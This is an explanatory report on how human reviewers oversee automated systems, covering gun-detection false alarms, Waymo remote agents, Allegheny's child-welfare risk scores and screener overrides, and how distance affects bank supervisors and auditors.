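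In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and classified 47 (5%) as unfounded, with causes such as firecrackers. They couldn't establish what had happened in the other 771 (82%). The share of alerts caused by gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the Comptroller that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun. Revolvers keep their spent casings, a casing may stay inside a car, and a gunman may pick up any left on the ground. Witnesses and even victims often refuse to talk to police. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says an untrained listener would recognise as gunfire. They may well be gunfire, but the company chose them, so they can't show how many of the 771 were real. Police also told the auditors that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later.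 The department doesn't track how often this happens, although it could.

New York's contract has a different measure, which ignores false alarms altogether:

score = alerts / (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

ShotSpotter's target score is 90%, calculated as alerts sent divided by alerts plus missed shootings. In Manhattan in February 2022, it sent 105 alerts, its sensors missed 25 confirmed shootings, and software or reviewers dismissed another five, giving a score of 105/135, or 78%. If reviewers had also forwarded 165 firecrackers as gunfire, the score would have been 270/300, or 90%. The contract penalises the company for misses and never for false alarms, though there is no sign that it inflated its score in this way.

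The contract's count of misses is also incomplete, because it includes only shootings that police learned about some other way. Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses in 2022, which gives a score of 88%. In 156 of those misses the sensors had detected nothing, so better reviewers could not have helped.

SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in the city never leads to an emergency call. The company uses this to explain why so many alerts lack a matching call, but if so few shootings are reported, many that ShotSpotter missed would also go uncounted. If police heard about only a quarter of the missed shootings, Manhattan's true number of misses would be 852 and its score would drop to 64%. That score is probably too low, since people are more likely to report a shooting with a victim than shots that hit nobody. The police estimate may also be too high if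 it counts false ShotSpotter alerts as unreported gunfire.

Having a second person replay the clips would show whether reviewers agree, but not whether they are right, because both would lack the same facts. A better test would be to stage gunshots and firecrackers at known times without warning the reviewers. The test would still need realistic street noise and enough different guns and buildings.

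### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, walked down a hallway holding a clarinet like a rifle. He wore camouflage and a tactical vest because he had dressed as a military character from a film for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. Software from the security company ZeroEyes flagged the clarinet in footage from a school camera.

According to TechSpot, ZeroEyes sends images of possible guns to its analysts, many of them former soldiers or police officers, who confirm or dismiss them before the company alerts anyone. The company has published no time limit for this review, but it promises alerts within seconds. In this case the analysts confirmed the clarinet as a suspected rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms for what the alert had described as a man in camouflage.

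While he was searching, dispatchers told him that the weapon might be a band instrument. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) attributes the correction to a closer look at the flagged image, while WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* attributes it to a further review of the school's cameras. If the flagged image was enough to recognise a clarinet, the analyst misread it, and a few more seconds might have prevented the error. If other footage was needed, the analyst had too little information.

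The analyst may also not have known about the dress-up day, which was common knowledge at the school. A costume would have explained the camouflage and vest, though it would not have ruled out a real gun.

ZeroEyes denies that anyone made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that it was better to send police than not to, and that school officials and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. On this view, the analyst should forward anything that could plausibly be a gun and leave the police to find out whether it is one.

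### How much doubt should trigger an alert

The argument for forwarding doubtful cases has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that the gun is real, M the harm done by a miss and F the harm done by a false alarm. Dismissing the alert causes an expected harm of p × M, and confirming it causes (1 − p) × F. The reviewer should confirm when the first is larger, which happens when

p > F / (F + M)

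At the earlier ratio of 19 to 1, the threshold is 5%. If missing a gun is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. A reviewer who follows this rule will confirm some alerts that are almost certainly wrong, but each decision can still be reasonable.

ZeroEyes is therefore right that confirming a clarinet as a gun doesn't by itself prove bad judgment. But the rule doesn't justify every false alarm, because it depends on an honest estimate of F, which is not small when armed officers enter a school expecting a gunman. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warns of "alarm fatigue". If repeated false alarms make staff or police respond more slowly to a real shooting, that delay is part of F.

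The people who set the threshold may not suffer these harms. The company could lose its contracts and its reputation if an analyst dismisses a real rifle, while students suffer most of the harm from a needless lockdown. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a reviewer who knows that software has found a gun and that seconds matter will tend to call it a weapon. The reviewer could be deferring to the software, or responding sensibly to the greater harm of missing a real gun. ZeroEyes could find out by hiding the software's result from its analysts without changing their instructions about doubtful cases.

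The company says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. To judge the company's threshold, a school would also need to know how many harmless objects the analysts confirmed as weapons in that time, and how many they dismissed.

A rough version of this calculation for New York assumes the worst case, that none of the unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 was real. Police then made 818 needless trips for 122 confirmed shootings, or 6.7 for each. Those trips took about 427 hours, or three and a half hours of one officer's time per confirmed shooting. Police could reasonably accept spending that time to reach a wounded person sooner. The auditors found that officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after a ShotSpotter alert than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire. The benefit is larger if nobody calls, because the police would otherwise not come.

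But that average combines clear recordings with doubtful ones. If 95% of the confirmed shootings came from the clearest half of the alerts, reviewers could dismiss the other 470 alerts and save hundreds of trips a month, but they would miss about six shootings. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on M and F, and the city can't calculate it unless it records how confident reviewers were.

A reviewer can also pass on an alert without confirming it. ZeroEyes could send the image to police as unverified while someone calls the school office. If the gun is real, officers are already on their way, and if it isn't, a secretary who knows about the dress-up day may be able to tell them before they arrive. This works only if the correction reaches everyone who received the alert.

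### A cancelled alert that still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a bag of crisps. Software from the company Omnilert flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Trained staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation didn't reach everyone. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later, drew their guns and handcuffed him.

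Baltimore County Public Schools uses software that searches footage from thousands of school cameras. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), its safety staff either cancel each alert or validate it, which means calling the police. Other staff receive the same notifications for information only. The table combines the district's timeline with the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as The Baltimore Banner reported them.

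| Time | Who acted | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert software | Camera footage | Issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety managers and a police department facilitator | The alert and its images | Cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | A text message with a link to the video | Reported it to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct |
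| 7:23 | Patrol officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

An Omnilert employee may have reviewed the image even earlier. Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* reports Omnilert's statement that the image "was verified and forwarded for assessment", but the district's timeline doesn't include a review by Omnilert.

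The designated reviewers, working from a central office, quickly got the answer right. The principal knew the school better but had only a phone. The inspector general found that someone who opened the link and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. The principal watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and reported what seemed to be an open alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

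Each handover also removed information. The safety staff had images that they judged harmless, but the patrol officers heard about a person with a weapon, and not about the doubt or the cancellation. When the officers later showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that it looked like a gun. The cause of the alert is also in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the crisp packet, while the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

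This kind of mistake becomes likely when many people receive alerts that are nearly always wrong. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. If 5,000 cancelled alerts each went to 15 people, and each person had a one-in-10,000 chance of acting on an alert by mistake, the district should expect seven or eight mistaken responses, even if its reviewers never made an error.

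The district could send alerts to principals only after the safety staff have validated them. That would have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but in a real emergency it would delay the warning to people in the building by a minute or two. The inspector general instead recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the Omnilert app, and hold training twice a year. Officials said principals had already received training in person but had no attendance records to prove it.

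The inspector general found no bias in the software, which doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part and asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. Investigators can't answer that by examining the software, because a person revived the alert.

Four students have since sued Omnilert, the school system and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). They allege that the district had no protocols to protect them from false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a procedure for cancelling alerts, but the evidence so far suggests that the cancellation recorded the reviewers' decision and did not stop the people who had already seen the alert.

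### A robotaxi's question about a school bus

The Waymo taxi that drove past a school bus in Austin was empty, so the only person involved in its decision was the remote agent in Michigan. Waymo's agents see live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. They answer questions and suggest what to do, but they don't steer or brake.

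The NTSB describes a clear, dry morning, with the bus's red lights flashing. The taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus before the taxi sent a query about the bus's signals, and another passed before the agent answered "No". In all, six vehicles, including the taxi, passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

The preliminary account doesn't explain the agent's mistake. The agent may have only glanced at the screen, or the image may have been poor or out of date. The other drivers could also have misled the agent, since cars don't normally drive past a bus that has its stop arms out. If the lights and arms were clear in the images, this was a visible error. Waymo could find out by showing the same images to other agents, with and without the passing cars.

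Ignorance of Texas law is a less likely explanation, because the question was about what the bus was doing, not what the law required. A normal transmission delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the taxi was standing still and Waymo told the US Senate that information takes an average of 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States.

The review made the outcome worse, because the taxi had already stopped correctly. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the machine acted on a person's wrong answer. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty taxi waiting until the bus moved off, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. If a wrong "No" is 999 times as bad, the agent should answer "No" only when the chance that the signals are on is below 0.1%. An agent who can't be that sure needs an answer that keeps the car stopped, such as "I can't tell".

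The mistake was discovered because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them. Without those cameras, Waymo's log might have shown only a question, an answer and an uneventful trip. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders who happened to see the cars. A company that checks its remote agents only against its own logs could miss such errors for a long time.

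The NTSB has since added another school bus incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

In November 2026, another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began to examine whether Waymo's software update had fixed cars that stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's school district has reported more than 20 violations. The number that involved a remote agent isn't public, so we can't tell from the January case whether human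 advice or software is the larger problem.

### What seven companies told the Senate

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an error rate from a list of known mistakes.

Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey considers this unsafe because traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable for questions that depend on local rules, but the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so that case provides no evidence that overseas agents do worse.

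Markey also objects that information takes longer to reach the Philippines, 250 milliseconds rather than 150. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.9 metres in 250 milliseconds and 2.3 metres in 150. The extra delay could be dangerous if someone were steering remotely, as Tesla allows its staff to do at up to 10 miles per hour. It matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice. However, occasional delays could be much longer than the average, and no federal standard limits the delay in remote assistance.

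The companies all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. His doubt is reasonable, because a car can reject bad advice only if its own sensors provide strong evidence against that advice, and it requests help when its evidence is weakest. The safeguard should work well if an agent tells a car to drive into a wall, but poorly if the agent misreads a school bus.

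### When everyone asks at once

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is enough if few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

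A short calculation shows why such delays can appear suddenly. Suppose requests arrive at random and take an agent 30 seconds each on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. If ρ is the share of the agent's time that requests take up, a standard formula gives the average wait for a single agent:

average wait = 30 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

An agent who is busy 90% of the time has only 10% left to work off a backlog, so a few requests in quick succession can delay everyone after them. A large team that shares one queue copes much better, because someone is usually about to become free.

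| Share of agents' time in use | Average wait, one agent | Average wait, 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | under 1 second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |

The large team is more efficient but gives its managers less warning, because waits are barely noticeable at 90% of capacity and still short at 95%. Above 100%, they grow for as long as the surge lasts. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 168 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 28 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 840 others ahead of it and waits six minutes.

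Slower answers have the same effect as more requests. If the team normally receives 105 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer, it is busy 75% of the time. If a confusing situation raises the answer time to 40 seconds, the same number of requests uses all of its capacity. Agents can catch up by answering faster, but then they have less time to notice a stop arm.

The number of junctions alone doesn't explain the backlog in San Francisco. If each of 7,000 junctions had led to one request, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request could have answered them all in 50 minutes. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer to answer, or reached fewer available agents. Poor mobile connections during the power cut may have slowed the video. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A car stuck behind another may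 need help too, so a long queue can create more requests.

Keeping a doubtful car stopped also does more harm during a surge. On a quiet street, a one-minute stop does almost no harm, but when hundreds of cars stop at junctions, they can block ambulances, as School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says happened in San Francisco. In the threshold formula, F rises with every car already waiting. An agent who sees one car at a time can't tell how high F is, so someone has to watch the whole city and change the instructions.

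Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars. Waymo eventually ordered its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. According to IoT Insider, it also admitted that the outage had exposed limits in its early procedures, which dated from when it had fewer cars.

More agents would be able to handle a larger surge of requests before the queue got out of control, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo chose to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Hundreds of cars had been sending separate requests about the same event. A car that has been told the whole district has lost power may not need to send a request, but if that information is wrong, it will mislead every car that receives it.

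## Child-abuse call screeners who know more than the algorithm

Hotline staff who handle reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide by telephone whether to send a social worker to a family they haven't met. Waymo's agents, who also work remotely, see little beyond what the car sends, but the hotline staff can question the caller and open the family's records. They usually know more about a case than the software that advises them.

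### A phone call, a file and a score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener records the allegations, checks the details with the caller and looks up everyone in the household in Allegheny County's data warehouse. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that produces a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor either "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. They make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

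The model uses hundreds of facts from government records, including past child-welfare reports, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health treatment. It doesn't use the call itself. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a report that a father had said he was using drugs again. A screener can act on that the same day, while government records may not show it for months, if ever.

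The first version, launched in August 2016, made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again, and whether the child would be placed outside the home. Screeners saw the highest score for any child on the report. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

### When some of the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros in place of the real values, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with those the model would have given with correct data. The sample was 11,802 reports in which a score appeared and the screener had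 a real choice. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately showing screeners false scores about children.

Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and overrode the flag on the other 34%. When the flag was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. The 34% includes mistaken flags, so the difference in override rates between correct and mistaken flags was somewhat larger than nine points.

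Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators, who never see the score, then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

The screeners paid some attention to the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that a working model would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

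*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), confirmed that screeners followed wrong scores less often. It also found that screeners deferred slightly to the tool when dismissing the report required approval. Paperwork may explain some of this deference. In interviews summarised by Allegheny County DHS, Kawakami and colleagues found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

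### Why the screeners overrode the wrong scores

The evidence doesn't establish that the screeners spotted the errors because of what callers told them. It comes from one agency, and the researchers could not vary what screeners knew.

The screeners could have overridden wrong scores without noticing any error. Suppose a screener averages the tool's score with her own estimate of the risk and investigates anything above 14. The tool gives two reports a 12, but the first should have been an 18. If her own estimates are 17 and 12, the averages are 14.5 and 12, so she investigates only the first.

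Her estimate of 17 could also have come from the file rather than the caller. The fault affected the model's inputs, but screeners could still see the correct values in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good result. A screener who read about five earlier reports in the file had made better use of data the model was supposed to have, while one who heard about a new threat on the phone had information the model could never have had. The county could test the effect of each source by giving some screeners only the file and others only the caller's account, using old reports with known scores.

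Experience may matter too, because these screeners learned to judge reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Newer staff may defer to the scores more, or may have less judgment of their own to weigh against them. Either way, overrides could become less reliable as the more experienced staff leave.

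### How screeners weigh the score

Kawakami and colleagues watched Allegheny screeners at work and found that they built a causal story from the details of each allegation, then used it to decide whether to trust the score. But the screeners didn't know which facts the model used or how it weighed them, so some reran the model with slightly different data to find out. A screener who doesn't know this can't easily tell whether the score already reflects a worrying fact, and may count that fact twice.

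*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a similar score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model put too much weight on the past and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

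The staff had some grounds for their complaint, since the developers had trained the model on Denver-area data that excluded Douglas County. But staff could also use "the model lacks context" to dismiss any score they disliked, and the transcripts alone can't show whether they were right. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when staff were still getting used to it.

### Whether overrides narrowed racial gaps

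Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues argued in 2022 that Allegheny's screeners made the tool's effects less racially unequal. The county objected to their data, in which the same child could be counted as several children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with new data from the county. The table shows the share of children whom screeners investigated and the share whom the model's labels would have selected.

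| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Every child the model labelled high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Only children with a mandatory flag | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The published comparison is between a gap of 7.1 points for the screeners and 17.9 for the model. It isn't quite fair to the model, because investigating every high-risk child would mean investigating 58% of all children, more than the screeners did. The rule in the last row, calculated from the same data, would investigate only 26%. A rule that investigated as many children as the screeners did would probably have a gap between those of these two rules. The screeners' gap is smaller than either, so the finding still holds, though the difference may be smaller than the published figures suggest.

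The overrides therefore seem to have stopped the model from widening the gap, but they did not clearly narrow the earlier gap. Fogliato and colleagues also found no significant change from the earlier period.

Allegheny County DHS gives the tool more credit, citing a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the racial gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8 after the launch. The researchers used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also reports smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the tool together with the policy changes around it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado, found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores.

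These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years, versions of the tool and levels of risk. A score could make screeners more even-handed with some families, while screeners moderate its effect on others.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. In the first analysis, the model alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners who used it. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Accuracy is hard to measure here because their reference standard was whether the child later went into foster care, which depends partly on whether anyone investigated.

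### What has become of the tool

The county still uses the algorithm. A second version replaced the first in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS, and later versions predict only removal from the home. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 produced a "high-risk protocol" label in place of the number, and the software selected an investigation by default. A score of 1 to 12 led to a "low-risk protocol" if all the children were at least seven, and the default was to screen the report out. Supervisors regularly override these defaults.

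It is therefore doubtful that the earlier results apply to the present system. In 2016 and 2017, screeners were best at correcting scores that were too low, but they had no default encouraging them to dismiss low-scoring reports. Today, a score that is too low can come with a recommendation to do nothing.

Several people have filed civil rights complaints about the tool over concerns that it could harden bias against people with disabilities, including mental illness, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). A lawyer for some of the families later said the US Justice Department had opened an investigation, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The department declined to comment.

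Allegheny County DHS's public description of its tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 report described the prediction more narrowly, as the chance that a judge would order the child's removal from home. A child can be harmed without being removed, so a screener who reads the score as a measure of all harm may trust it too much.

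### Swapping decisions between identical cases

The Allegheny studies can't isolate what screeners know from what the model knows. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that comes closer. Let X be the algorithm's inputs, D the human's decision and Y what later turned out to be true. If the human adds no information beyond X, then

P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

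If the human has no information beyond the algorithm's inputs, then once we know those inputs, knowing the human's decision doesn't help us predict the outcome. To test this, we can pair cases with identical inputs and swap the human decisions within each pair. The swapped decisions should be about as good as the originals. If swapping usually makes them worse, the human could tell apart cases that the algorithm could not.

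The two reports in each of these five hypothetical pairs have the same inputs. An error means investigating a family that didn't need help or dismissing one that did.

| Pair | Report A | Report B | Errors | Errors after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed help, investigated | No need, dismissed | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Needed help, investigated | No need, dismissed | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Needed help, investigated | No need, dismissed | 0 | 2 |
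| 4 | Needed help, dismissed | No need, investigated | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Needed help, investigated | No need, investigated | 1 | 1 |

The screener made three errors, and swapping every pair would produce seven. Luck could explain this, so the test randomly swaps each pair or leaves it alone, many times over. Swapping pair 5 doesn't change the number of errors. The other four can be swapped or kept in 16 ways, of which one produces fewer errors than the screener made, four produce the same number and 11 produce more. Counting ties as half gives 3/16, or 19%. A screener with no extra information would do this well about one time in five, so five pairs are too few to rule out luck.

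Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was a simple points score with nine inputs, such as pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and 55% of the doctors' decisions were correct. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been 79% accurate, but it would have missed 27% of those who needed admission. The doctors missed about 1%.

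The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in two and changed nothing in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those inputs, the chance of a split at least this far in their favour would be less than one in ten billion. The doctors might have asked whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Doctors can therefore have useful information that a simple rule lacks, even when the rule is more accurate.

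The test would be harder to use in Allegheny, because nobody fully learns what was happening in a family that the county didn't investigate. The county could use later hospital treatment for injuries as the outcome. But a good investigation may prevent the injury, which would make a correct decision look like a false alarm. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome.

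### Reviewers who see only what the model saw

Many review centres show their staff exactly what the model used, as when alert reviewers get only the machine's clip. If the test matches cases on that whole record, the result will be negative except by chance, because the reviewers have no other information to use in their decisions. In principle, some algorithm could extract everything these reviewers do from the record.

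A negative result is harder to interpret when staff do have other sources, because they may have extra facts but defer to the machine anyway, or the sample may be too small. Only six of the first 100 pairs of emergency patients affected the result, and they split five to one, which could happen by luck about 6% of the time. A centre that stopped there might have wrongly concluded that its doctors added nothing. Photographs and long conversations are also hard to pair, because no two are identical. If the pairs are only roughly alike, reviewers may seem to have private information when they have just noticed a difference in the record.

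A negative result also does not mean that the model already in use is as good as its reviewers. A centre can check this by repeating the test on pairs of cases that the model scored the same, whatever their records contain. If swapping now makes the decisions worse, the reviewers are finding something in the record that the model missed. For example, they may understand a sarcastic message or notice that a case is unlike anything in the model's training data. They can also recognise that the record contains too little information to support any decision, and escalate the case.

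Allegheny's database fault is an example of an error that such reviewers could catch. Suppose two families both score 6, and the model has counted no earlier reports for either. A screener who opens the files finds that one family really has none and the other has five. She needs only the original files and time to read them, not private information, to treat the families differently. The tool showed screeners a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file.

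## Auditors and inspectors who work at a distance

Auditors and inspectors judge whole organisations, such as banks, drug factories or AI companies, rather than one family at a time as call screeners do. Nobody can read everything an organisation produces, so auditors must choose what to ask for, and those who rarely visit may not know what is worth asking about. Economists have measured how distance affects bank supervisors and company auditors. Their studies don't involve AI, but some isolate the effect of distance better than most research on AI review does.

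### Information that survives being sent

Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to transmit impersonally. Its meaning doesn't depend on who collected it. A borrower's repayment history is hard information. A loan officer's impression that the borrower is hiding something is soft, because its value depends on who formed it and how. The officer can write the impression down, but a reader at head office can't easily tell how much weight to give it.

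In Stein's (2002) model, from *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, small firms with a single manager tend to do better when information is soft and nobody can pass it on credibly. Large hierarchies do better when staff can easily "harden" what they know and send it upwards.

The same distinction applies to a reviewer's record. An organisation can add a field for a patient's allergies, but a field for "something seemed wrong" is much less useful to a reader who doesn't know the writer. To use soft information, the organisation may have to send the reviewer to the site or let someone there make the decision.

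### When a bank's examiners moved away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States from Washington and dozens of field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) used the OCC's old internal telephone directories to find when field offices opened and closed. It then compared banks that lost their nearest office with other banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time.

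After a closure, the affected banks' ratio of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) to assets fell by 3.7%, which would take a bank from 10% to about 9.6%. The ratio fell because the banks paid out more to shareholders, with dividends rising 10% more than at other banks, and not because of unusual losses. Their chance of failure rose by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points per quarter, or one to two extra failures a year for every thousand banks. Most of that increase came two to three years after the closure.

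The design supports a causal reading. The OCC usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business, not because the small office's banks were in trouble. Before the closures, capital had followed similar trends at both groups of banks. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC doesn't supervise, showed no effect. When a new office opened, nearby banks became safer by a similar amount.

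It is less certain that distance itself was the cause. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?*, a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same economists, reports that the effect was stronger when a closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. But in the working paper, this pattern isn't statistically significant for all banks together. With the strictest controls, it appears only in one size group, which supplied about 4% of the observations. A closure can also disrupt a supervisor's work in other ways, for example if experienced examiners resign rather than move.

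The OCC's headquarters could see every bank's capital in the bank's regular reports, so a lack of capital data can't explain the result. It was harder to judge from those reports how risky a bank's loans were, and so how much capital it needed. Local supervisors often know more about this, and they can require a bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum.

*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage) found a similar effect at small community banks. The study covered 11 office closures by three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Banks in the same county often answer to different regulators, so some lost their nearby supervisor while their neighbours did not. The affected banks increased their lending by 6% to 10% and shifted towards riskier loans, such as commercial property loans. Banks whose regulator had closed its nearby office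 before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it.

The affected banks also set aside less money for loans that might go bad, and they set it aside later. Supervisors need soft information to judge these decisions because the amount depends on the bank's own estimate of its future losses. An examiner who knows the managers and the local property market is better placed to challenge that estimate.

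Lim and colleagues studied only 11 closures and had to assume that the nearest office supervised each bank. Their study also overlaps with that of Gopalan and colleagues, since five of the 11 offices belonged to the OCC. But unlike Gopalan and colleagues, they found a clear link with distance. Banks took more risk the further away their new supervisor was.

### Company auditors near and far

Evidence on company auditors is weaker because companies choose their own. *Geographic Proximity between Auditor and Client* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2012) examined 12,439 annual accounts of American companies from 2002 to 2005. About 80% of the audits came from an office in the same metropolitan area as the company's headquarters.

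They judged audit quality by "abnormal accruals". Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as money a customer owes. They depend partly on estimates, which managers can skew to make profits look better. A statistical model predicts a company's accruals, and the abnormal part is the amount by which actual accruals are above or below that prediction.

Abnormal accruals averaged 8.5% of assets at companies with a local auditor and 10.5% at the others. Adjusting for differences such as company size and financial health reduced this gap from 2 percentage points to 0.4, so local auditors' clients had abnormal accruals about 4% smaller than distant auditors' clients did.

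The study found a gap of about 12% for companies with one line of business in one region, and no significant difference for companies with several. This fits the idea that nearby auditors have better information. If a company does most of its business elsewhere, an auditor near its headquarters is still far from most of what needs checking.

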